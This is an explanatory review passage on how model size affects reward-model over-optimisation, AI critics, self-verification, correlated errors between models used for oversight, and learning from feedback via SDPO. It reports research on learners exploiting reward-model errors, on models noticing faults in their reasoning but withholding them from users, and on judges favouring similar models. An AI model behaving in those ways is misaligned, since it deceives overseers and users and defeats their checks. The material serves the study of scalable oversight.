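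$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO.) Each method has its own fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-$n$ formula has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$ and returns to zero when $d = 4$. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$.

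One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a confused description of a tornado. The small reward model scored this 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. (Single questions are noisy. Out of 30,000 answers it picked a pothole, which has a higher gold score than the sponge.)

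Gao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to noise. Picking the highest score also picks answers that the reward model happened to overrate, so quality rises more slowly than the score. Noise alone would not make quality fall, and they think it falls mainly because the reward model is less accurate on answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

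Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the learner could improve for longer before quality fell. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted every reward-model size. The usual KL divergence penalty was less useful than expected. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

Changing the size of the learner made much less difference. Gao and colleagues compared learners with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less, as in the later experiments of Hou and colleagues. Quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same, so the larger learner did not seem to exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner. Gao and colleagues got similar results with reward models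 of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. Two learner sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers note that neither learner was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

The formula also suggests a use for fresh human judgment. Suppose developers split training into $k$ rounds, each covering a distance $d/k$, and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each round. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

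$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of new comparisons. Bai and colleagues had already found such a benefit in practice. They trained two 52-billion-parameter models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of early models' answers. For the other, two thirds of the comparisons involved answers from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

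### What does a thousand times more feedback buy?

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons but found no equally simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not. A sonnet experiment in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this. DPO with 65 to 325 pairs raised a small model's textual similarity score by at most 0.28 points, and the largest set, which reused 65 prompts, did not raise it at all.

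In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, three researchers at MIT propose a formula for the missing relationship:

$$\text{gain} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}.$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, and $K$ is the optimisation effort, measured as the KL divergence that the developer allows. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm is natural. The formula holds up to a constant factor when both $K$ and $\log(pM)$ are large.

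Both limits come from assuming that answer quality follows a bell curve. Raising the average by $\Delta$ requires a KL divergence of $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$, so a divergence of $K$ raises it by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Comparisons are limited because $M$ of them cover at most $2M$ answers and, in this simplified model, provide no information about any others. The best of $2M$ random answers is expected to be only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above the average, a gap that grows slowly with $M$ because exceptional answers are rare.

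Suppose a developer goes from 1,000 comparisons to a million, with $p = 1$ and effort not the limit. The logarithm doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, so the gain grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41%. The next thousandfold increase, to a billion comparisons, adds only another 22%. With $p = 0.1$, the first increase would add 58%. The allowed divergence also has to grow. If it stayed at 6.9, the additional 999,000 comparisons would add nothing under the formula.

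To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the larger model. They then measured the largest gain from using each trained model to choose among up to 8,192 answers from a fixed learner. A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. Because the fit adds a constant $a$, the percentage increase in measured gains can differ from the theoretical 41%.

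The evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence that it follows the square root of the logarithm. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (99.0% of the variation explained, against 99.2%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root of the logarithm had a clearer advantage for the two larger models. Growth in proportion to $M$ or to $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse in every case. The team did not train any learners on these scores, so the results leave out the further losses that Hou and colleagues saw between selecting good answers and learning to produce them.

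### Why do the gains shrink?

The simplest explanation is that a larger learner has less room to improve. This accounts for much of the fall in absolute gain on GSM8K, where the 7-billion-parameter model began with only 24 points to gain. It explains the results of Hou and colleagues less convincingly. Their 9-billion-parameter learner began at an average of 32.3% on the three reasoning tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. Their 200-billion-parameter learner gained 1.9 points, which would be the same share of its errors only if it had started at about 71%. The paper doesn't report its starting score, but 71% seems unlikely for a 2024 model on tests this hard, so the share of errors removed probably fell as well.

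Larger learners may also gain less if their answers to a prompt are more alike in quality. In the MIT formula, the gain is proportional to $\sigma$, the spread in quality among the learner's own answers. A smaller spread would therefore reduce the gain even if those answers were all well below the maximum score. However, the MIT team used only one learner, so nobody has yet tested whether $\sigma$ shrinks with learner size in their setting.

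Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models cause the decline. A larger reward model did help their small learner, which supports this. But the gain still declined with learner size when they used a reward model of 200 billion parameters, as large as the largest learner. Gao and colleagues found that their larger learner did not over-optimise more, which is evidence against the idea that large learners are better at exploiting the errors of small reward models. DPO has no separate reward model, yet its absolute gain on GSM8K also fell as the learner grew.

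A reward model can be weak for reasons other than size, though. Bai and colleagues tested one on three sets of comparisons. The first compared answers from early models, the second compared answers that an earlier reward model had selected, and the third compared answers from models further trained on fresh preferences. The reward model's accuracy fell from 74% to 70% to 67% as the answers improved. If human labels contain little information about the difference between two good answers, a larger reward model trained on the same labels can't learn that difference. This explanation is consistent with the 200-billion-parameter test. If it is right, labels on a strong learner's own answers are more useful than additional labels on old ones.

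Some of the decline also comes from the choice of measure, as the GSM8K results show for DPO. Yuan's experiment shows how much a scoring rule can matter even at a fixed model size. Midway through training, his model's extraction score appeared to have collapsed to 62% under exact matching, but it was 99% once he accepted harmless variations such as "Item 1" for "1".

Unlike test scores, ratings from direct comparisons have no upper limit. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the Bradley-Terry model with a different unit, so a lead of $\Delta$ points means a winning chance of $1/(1 + 10^{-\Delta/400})$. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare language models of different sizes, preference training added about the same number of Elo points at each size. A large model therefore beat its version from before the training about as often as a small one did.

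AI judges' ratings of chat answers also have problems, particularly for small learners. Mahadik and colleagues had two AI judges rank nine DPO settings by the quality of the resulting chat answers. The judges' rankings agreed closely for learners with 1.7 billion parameters or more (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98), but at 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27. For their 4-billion-parameter learner, the learning rate that gave the best average on fixed tests was five times the one that gave the best chat ratings, so the choice of measure also affects how developers train a model.

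The human ratings therefore don't establish whether preference training loses value in conversation. Hou and colleagues measured the effect of learner size only on reasoning tests, and the parallel lines come from 2022 learners with at most 52 billion parameters. Larger learners could gain less on reasoning tests and still benefit just as much as smaller ones on tasks where people's preferences define success.

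## Do larger models write better critiques?

A critic has to explain what is wrong with an answer in words an overseer can check, whereas a reward model only has to rank answers. Larger models write better critiques on most of the tasks researchers have tried. But larger learners also make mistakes that are harder to find, and a critic may make the same ones.

### Summaries that are harder to fault

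Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran the main experiment on critic size in 2022. They used topic-based summarisation, in which a model summarises one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Human labellers wrote summaries for more than 6,000 questions about stories, encyclopedia articles and web pages. They also wrote critiques of model summaries and judged whether the models' own critiques were helpful. The team fine-tuned five pretrained models to imitate the labellers on all these tasks at once, so each model could use what it learned from writing summaries to critique them. The team ranked the models by prediction error after fine-tuning, so the results show whether critiques improve or worsen with scale, but not by how much for each tenfold increase in parameters.

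Each model then criticised its own summaries. Labellers found no flaws in more than 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. Even so, labellers rated a larger share of self-critiques helpful as model size increased. This was also true among only the summaries in which labellers had found a flaw themselves.

The team also paired every critic with every learner. Better learners' summaries were harder for any given critic to criticise, but better critics wrote more helpful critiques of any given learner's summaries. When models critiqued their own summaries, the improvement in critiquing outweighed the added difficulty.

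The best model's critiques were still helpful much less often than human ones. The training data contained more critiques of strong models' summaries, which may have favoured the larger models, though the team thinks this effect was small. A more serious problem is that the labellers, whose judgments were the standard, missed many flaws when working unaided.

To get a more reliable standard, the team added four synthetic tasks in which a program could check both answers and critiques.

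| Task | What the model must produce | What counts as a valid critique |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | True or false values that satisfy a logical formula | A clause of the formula that the values fail to satisfy |
| Alphabetising | A list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order |
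| Reading comprehension | Answers to two multiple-choice questions | The question with the wrong answer, and the right answer |

If a model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, the valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. Self-critiques of wrong answers like this one generally improved with scale, but less consistently than self-critiques of summaries. Saunders and colleagues therefore see no strong reason to treat the improvement as a fundamental trend. They also don't know whether it would persist if both learner and critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

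### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A model may be able to detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generation (producing an answer), discrimination (telling whether it is flawed) and critique (saying what the flaw is). They put all three on one scale by using each to supply an answer to the same question:

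1. For generation, the model writes one answer.
2. For discrimination, the model writes two answers and estimates the probability that each contains a flaw. The team keeps the answer with the lower probability.
3. For critique, the model writes two answers and one critique of each. A person, or a program in the synthetic tasks, checks whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is. The team keeps the answer that comes off better.

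One measure of quality is how often the kept answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model. Generation scores 50% by definition. The maximum for choosing the best of $N$ answers is $1 - 1/(2N)$. For two answers this is 75%, because half the time the ordinary answer is the chosen one, which counts as a tie. If discrimination scored 62% and critique 57%, the five-point gap would mean that the model's flaw estimates contain useful information that is missing from its critiques.

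Discrimination and critique both beat generation on every task the models could do at all. On summaries, discrimination also beat critique, by about the same margin at every scale. Among the synthetic tasks, discrimination was ahead on 3-SAT, while critique was ahead on addition and reading comprehension. The measured gap may have fallen on most of these tasks as models grew, but it rose on reading comprehension.

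Critique can score higher than discrimination partly because the procedure favours it. A person or program rejects invalid critiques, but nobody corrects the model's estimates of whether an answer is flawed. The gap between the two on summaries may therefore be larger than measured. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer improved the critique score, but the score still seemed to fall short of discrimination.

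The gap matters most when an overseer cannot judge an answer without help and rejects it only if a critique is convincing. Flaws that the model can detect but not explain would then go unpenalised. Training could over-optimise the learner by pushing it towards answers that contain such flaws but look good to the overseer.

Some of the gap may not come from unexplained flaws, though. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a careless labeller's writing style and guess that the summary is bad without finding any error. Critiques can also reveal things that labels cannot, such as a security hole that no labeller knows about but a programmer could confirm once a critic describes it.

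Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so researchers can check whether the flaws they note there also reach the user. *RPCBench* (2026) tested these models on recommendation requests with faulty premises. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses (21%), the model identified the fault in its working but left it out of its final answer. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in questions about images. Across 14 models, an average of only a third of final answers pointed out the fault. Within the Qwen3-VL family, a combined score for detecting, diagnosing and dealing with the fault rose from 38.7 at 8 billion parameters to 47.4 at 235 billion, but Gemma 3 models hardly improved with size. Some families differed by more than 30 points.

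In both tests the faults were in the user's request, and nobody had asked for a critique. The models may have left out the faults because training rewards compliance, even though they could explain them. An overseer could recover some, but not all, of these critiques by reading the models' working. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' working and found that the models sometimes went on to a correct answer without ever mentioning the mistake.

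### Where is checking easier than answering?

Much of the other research on critic size scores only the critic's verdict of right or wrong, so it measures discrimination more than critique. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) built one such test, CriticBench, in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*. They collected 3,000 answers, a third each from GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and deliberately picked convincing wrong ones. The critic had to analyse each answer before judging it, but a correct verdict counted even if the analysis was wrong.

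In one example, a pack of four razors costs \$4, each pack bought comes with another one free, and the buyer has a \$2 coupon. Google's PaLM-2-L, the largest model in its family, answered that a buyer taking two packs would pay 75 cents per razor. When asked to critique this answer, the model pointed out that the second pack was free and corrected the price to 25 cents.

Only the largest models had such success, while medium-sized and smaller models did little better than guessing on all three subjects. PaLM-2-L was clearly better than chance on mathematics and TruthfulQA, but on code it was right only 54% of the time. When PaLM-2 models judged their own answers, larger ones did better only on mathematics. Luo and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors are often slips that a second look can catch, whereas a wrong answer on TruthfulQA usually comes from a false belief that also misleads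 the critic.

Self-criticism also gave a small practical benefit. On GSM8K, the team sampled 64 answers per question, discarded those the model judged wrong, and took a majority vote among the rest. They skipped the check on questions where the model was already confident. Compared with an ordinary vote, this removed 16% of PaLM-2's errors and about 10% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 was already 95.8% accurate, so its gain was only about five problems.

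Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the advantage of checking over answering a formal definition. For a learner $f$ and a checker $g$, the generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

$J$ is average quality, which is accuracy for mathematics, and $\hat{u}_g$ is the checker's score for an answer. The function $w$ turns that score into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for answers to keep and 0 for answers to discard, and the gap for mathematics is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. In self-checking, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

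They also define a relative gap, which is the share of errors removed, worked out for each question $x$ and then averaged. When quality is accuracy, it is

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J_x(f)}{1 - J_x(f)}\right].$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60 of 100 attempts, then checks its own answers and keeps 64, of which 48 are correct. Accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, so the gap is 15 points. The relative gap is 37.5%, because the largest possible gain was 40 points.

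Song and colleagues measured both gaps in Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pretrained, sampling 128 answers per question. On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

On factual questions, models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. A Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and checking changed this by less than a point. Song and colleagues' explanation is that checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited. The 72-billion-parameter model went from 9% to 26%, while smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. A finished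 Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, but checking it can still be too hard for a small model.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, qualify the result on facts. They taught invented facts to eight open models, two sizes from each of four families. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could state it, and this gap usually closed with more training. Tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers fitted the same pattern. The models could neither recognise nor produce the answer for poorly documented events. With somewhat more coverage they could recognise it but not produce it, and for well-documented events they could do both.

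The two findings are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas Song and colleagues' models checked only answers they had written themselves. A model that can recognise the right name but never writes it gains nothing from checking its own attempts. Recognition also has a weakness that matters for critics, since models that Davidson and colleagues trained on a changed fact gave the new answer but still accepted the old one.

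### Why do strong models gain little from checking themselves?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine kinds of task and found that stronger models gained no more from self-checking than weaker ones. They measured the gain in percentage points. Song and colleagues also found no trend in that measure in *Mind the Gap*, so the two papers' results need not conflict.

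Reasoning training also made a difference. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Lu and colleagues suggest that when a model already checks its work while answering, a separate check finds few additional errors. Counting phrases is a crude test, since a model can write "wait" without finding an error.

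The errors that remain are also harder for the same model to catch. In both Qwen families, reasoning training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at checking answers from other families. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) gives similar evidence from reasoning about sound recordings, where some of the best critics were worse at finding errors in their own reasoning than in other models'.

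Checking models from other families gave the largest gains, but that comparison partly reflects differences in the learners' ability. When a strong model checks itself, the learner is equally strong, while its average over other families includes many weaker learners.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Variation in Verification* that wrong answers from stronger learners are harder to detect. On mathematics problems that every learner in the study sometimes got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak learners often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

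A larger checker did not always help. On problems of medium difficulty, checkers that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the rates at which they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they may reject a correct answer if their own solution is wrong. With strong learners, GPT-4o as a checker added little more than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

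### What if the critic makes the same mistake?

A critic that solves the problem itself will miss an error if it arrives at the same wrong answer. Suppose a learner and a critic each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the critic would miss only about one in 30 of the learner's errors. If they chose the same wrong answer on 5% of all questions, the critic would miss half of the learner's errors, even with the same 90% accuracy.

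Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap with

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Subtracting it matters because two accurate models often agree just by being right. A $\kappa_p$ of zero means the models agree no more than chance. In the example above, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.81. If both models are right on 87% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 5%, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.92 and $\kappa_p$ is about 0.57.

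Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes overlapped only slightly more on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found the same trend on other data. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but more accurate models shared more errors even after the team controlled for developer. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the overlap, because two models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as making the same mistake.

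Shared errors also distort the scores that models give each other. When Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge written answers without an answer key, it marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges in the study favoured models similar to themselves, even after the team controlled for accuracy.

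Using a critic from another developer should therefore help, but less as models improve. Both studies measured overlap mainly on multiple-choice questions, and neither tested written critiques. Two models that choose the same wrong option may still describe different flaws when criticising an essay or a program.

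## Do larger models learn more from critiques?

In the earliest experiments, small models could hardly act on feedback. Since 2022, some studies have found that larger models benefit more from feedback, and others that they benefit less.

### The first tests

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) first tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, on an artificial task. A program generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words, and the model had to remove up to three of them named in the feedback. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly. OpenAI had not published the models' sizes, so the sizes below are outside estimates.

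| Model | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

Scheurer and colleagues got almost the same GPT-3 results when they repeated the test in 2023. The strict scoring may exaggerate the jump, though, because a model that removed the right words but changed one other word would get no credit.

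Scheurer and colleagues then used only the largest models to summarise Reddit posts. They wrote critiques of 100 summaries, InstructGPT produced 20 refinements of each summary, and GPT-3 was trained on the refinements that best matched the critiques. Human evaluators preferred GPT-3's new summaries to those the posters wrote 51% of the time, compared with 44% when GPT-3 was trained on the original, uncorrected summaries. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so this difference is weak evidence by itself. There is better evidence that InstructGPT used the critiques, because its refinements included their points 72% of the time, compared with 15% when it refined summaries without seeing the critiques.

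Saunders and colleagues compared models of different sizes on summarization, using critiques each model wrote of its own summaries. With or without a critique, refinement improved the large models' summaries but had little or no effect on the small models'. In the main comparison, a model could keep its original summary if it judged the refinement to be worse. Without that option, small models did exceptionally badly at refining from critiques.

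Even for the large models, a critique was better than none only if the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. In another method, the model wrote eight refinements without critiques and kept the one it judged least likely to contain a flaw. This may have worked better than refining from the best critique, although the results were noisy. Choosing the best of eight completely new answers, which takes about as much computing power as choosing among critiques, was also competitive.

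Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports a result that seems to point the other way. The method begins with a model that will answer harmful requests. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The developers then ask the model how its answer was harmful, and it writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises against the plan for the same reasons.

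The Anthropic team tested whether the critique was necessary by asking models of different sizes to revise their answers without one. A 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human judgments of harmlessness, scored revisions made with and without critiques. Critiques improved the scores of small models' revisions but made very little difference for large models. When a 52-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques, they were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its original answers. The team kept the critique step partly because it makes the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

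### Why did critiques help small models in one case?

The critiques contained different amounts of new information. In the word-removal task, only the critique identified the words to remove. In *Constitutional AI*, the learner wrote the critique itself, and the revision request already included an instruction to remove anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The critique therefore mainly let the model work out what was wrong before rewriting. A large model may be able to do this without writing it down, while a small model gets more from the extra step.

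The revisions also differed in difficulty. In the wifi example, the model could make its answer harmless by refusing and giving the reason from its critique, which it copied almost word for word. To correct a summary, a model has to find the right information in the passage and fit it into the summary. A small model may be able to do the first kind of revision but not the second.

Saunders and colleagues and *Constitutional AI* both found that an ordinary self-written critique added little to what a large model achieved by revising directly. The harmlessness scores may also understate the difference, because reward-model scores become less reliable when answers are already good.

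The value of a critique depends on how much new information it gives the model and whether the model can use it. Larger models tend to get less new information from critiques but to be better at using it. Critiques from an outside source are more likely to stay valuable at large sizes than critiques the model writes itself.

### Training on an error message

In January 2026, Hübotter and colleagues introduced self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which uses the learner's own reaction to feedback to train it. In their programming experiments, it works as follows:

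1. The learner writes eight answers to a problem without seeing any feedback.
2. A program runs each answer and returns an error message or the details of a failed test. If one of the eight answers passes, it can also serve as a worked solution for the others.
3. The same model now receives the problem and the feedback. It doesn't write a new answer. Instead, it goes through its original answer and calculates how likely each possible next token is at every position, now that it can see the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues call the model in this role the self-teacher.
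4. Training moves the learner's probabilities, calculated without the feedback, towards those of the self-teacher.

In one illustration, a user asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$. The learner writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The self-teacher differs from the learner only around the `+ 1`, which makes the list include $n$.

For a problem $x$, an answer $y$ and feedback $f$, the loss adds up the disagreement at each position $t$:

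$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,x, f, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. Training treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed targets. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

Reducing this loss has the same effect as giving every possible token its own score. Reinforcement learning papers call such a score an advantage. A positive advantage makes a token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In SDPO, the advantage of a token $\hat{y}$ at position $t$ is

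$$A_t^{\text{SDPO}}(\hat{y}) = \log \frac{\pi(\hat{y}\,|\,x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat{y}\,|\,x, y_{<t})}.$$

As an invented example, suppose that after `range(1, n` the learner gives a plus sign a probability of 0.90 and a closing bracket a probability of 0.08. When the learner also sees the feedback, these change to 0.10 and 0.85. The plus sign then has an advantage of $\log(0.10/0.90) = -2.2$, and the bracket has an advantage of $\log(0.85/0.08) = +2.4$. If the word `list` is equally likely with and without the feedback, its advantage is zero and training leaves it alone.

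Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, uses much less information. It gives each of the $G$ answers to a problem a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and compares this with the group's average:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without that step, if two of eight programs pass, each passing program gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. Every token in a failing program receives the same −0.25, including those in correct lines. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, whereas SDPO can still learn from the error messages.

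### Larger learners gained more from SDPO

On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO removed 29% of the model's errors and GRPO removed 18%. SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

SDPO's lead over GRPO came partly from scoring individual tokens and partly from the feedback itself. Averaging SDPO's advantages into one number per answer lowered its accuracy, but it still beat GRPO.

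They then compared Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO for the smaller models and clearly better for the larger ones. In the older Qwen2.5 family, it was better at 7 billion parameters but worse at 1.5 billion. (The paper also reports similar results for the two methods on "Qwen2.5-8B". There is no Qwen2.5 model of that size, so this is probably a slip for the 3-billion-parameter model.)

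Hübotter and colleagues think small models fail because they are poor at working out from feedback where they went wrong. This is supported by a test of a mixed method, which gives each token a weighted average of the two advantages, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's and 0.1 on SDPO's. The mixture was much better than pure SDPO for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but slightly worse for the stronger models. GRPO's pass-or-fail signal seems to limit the harm when a weak model misinterprets the feedback.

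*Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) reports a more severe example of the same problem. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained by self-distillation alone, its score on competition mathematics problems fell from 13% to 2%, and its answers shrank to under 300 tokens. Adding an outcome reward and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model kept training stable.

All of this feedback came from running code or from the learner's own successful programs, so the experiments don't measure how the value of human criticism changes with model size. The successful programs helped more than the error messages. After 60 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter learner reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with its own successful programs alone and 48.3% with both.

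Error messages can still help when the learner has no solution to copy. Hübotter and colleagues took nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved and trained the model on each one separately with SDPO. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated sampling without training and 36% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. At the start, even the self-teacher solved hardly any of these problems after seeing the feedback. A learner may therefore benefit from feedback before it can write a successful refinement, so the refinement tests of 2022 could underestimate small models.

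### Can developers predict the gain before training?

If small models gain less because they can't use the feedback, a test before training should reveal this. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, measured a model's accuracy on programming problems with and without feedback in view. They then trained it by self-distillation for 50 steps. For Qwen3 models of the same four sizes, the results closely followed

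$$\text{gain} \approx 1.5 \times \text{gap} - 1.6,$$

where both the gain and the initial gap are in percentage points. A model that scores 10 points higher with feedback should therefore gain about 13.5 points from training. If feedback helps it by only one point, it should gain nothing. The gain can exceed the initial gap because the self-teacher uses almost the same weights as the learner and improves along with it.

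The line explains 98% of the variation, but it is fitted to only four points, one for each model size. A similar line fitted six kinds of feedback given to Qwen3-8B. But the slope was only 0.66 for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, so developers would have to measure it for each model family. The result still gives a plausible reason for the trend that Hübotter and colleagues found, which is that size matters to the extent that a larger model gets more out of reading the feedback.

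### Does the learner improve on new problems?

Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested SDPO on the same 131 programming problems, though they hid half of each problem's tests during training. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. They trained each of three models four times, for 200 steps per run.

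The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. "Practised problems" are those used in training, scored on tests the learner had not seen.

| Learner | SDPO, practised problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO greatly improved the learners' programs for problems they had trained on, but made the learners slightly or much worse at new ones. GRPO slightly improved their performance on new problems. After SDPO, Qwen3-14B also produced fewer distinct solutions to each training problem, which suggests that it was memorising particular programs.

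SDPO's lead on the practised problems depended partly on when training stopped. Hübotter and colleagues stopped after 80 steps, and Adhinarta and colleagues also found SDPO ahead at that point. With the Qwen3 models, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps. By step 200, Qwen3-14B scored 49.2% with GRPO and 45.4% with SDPO on the hidden tests of practised problems.

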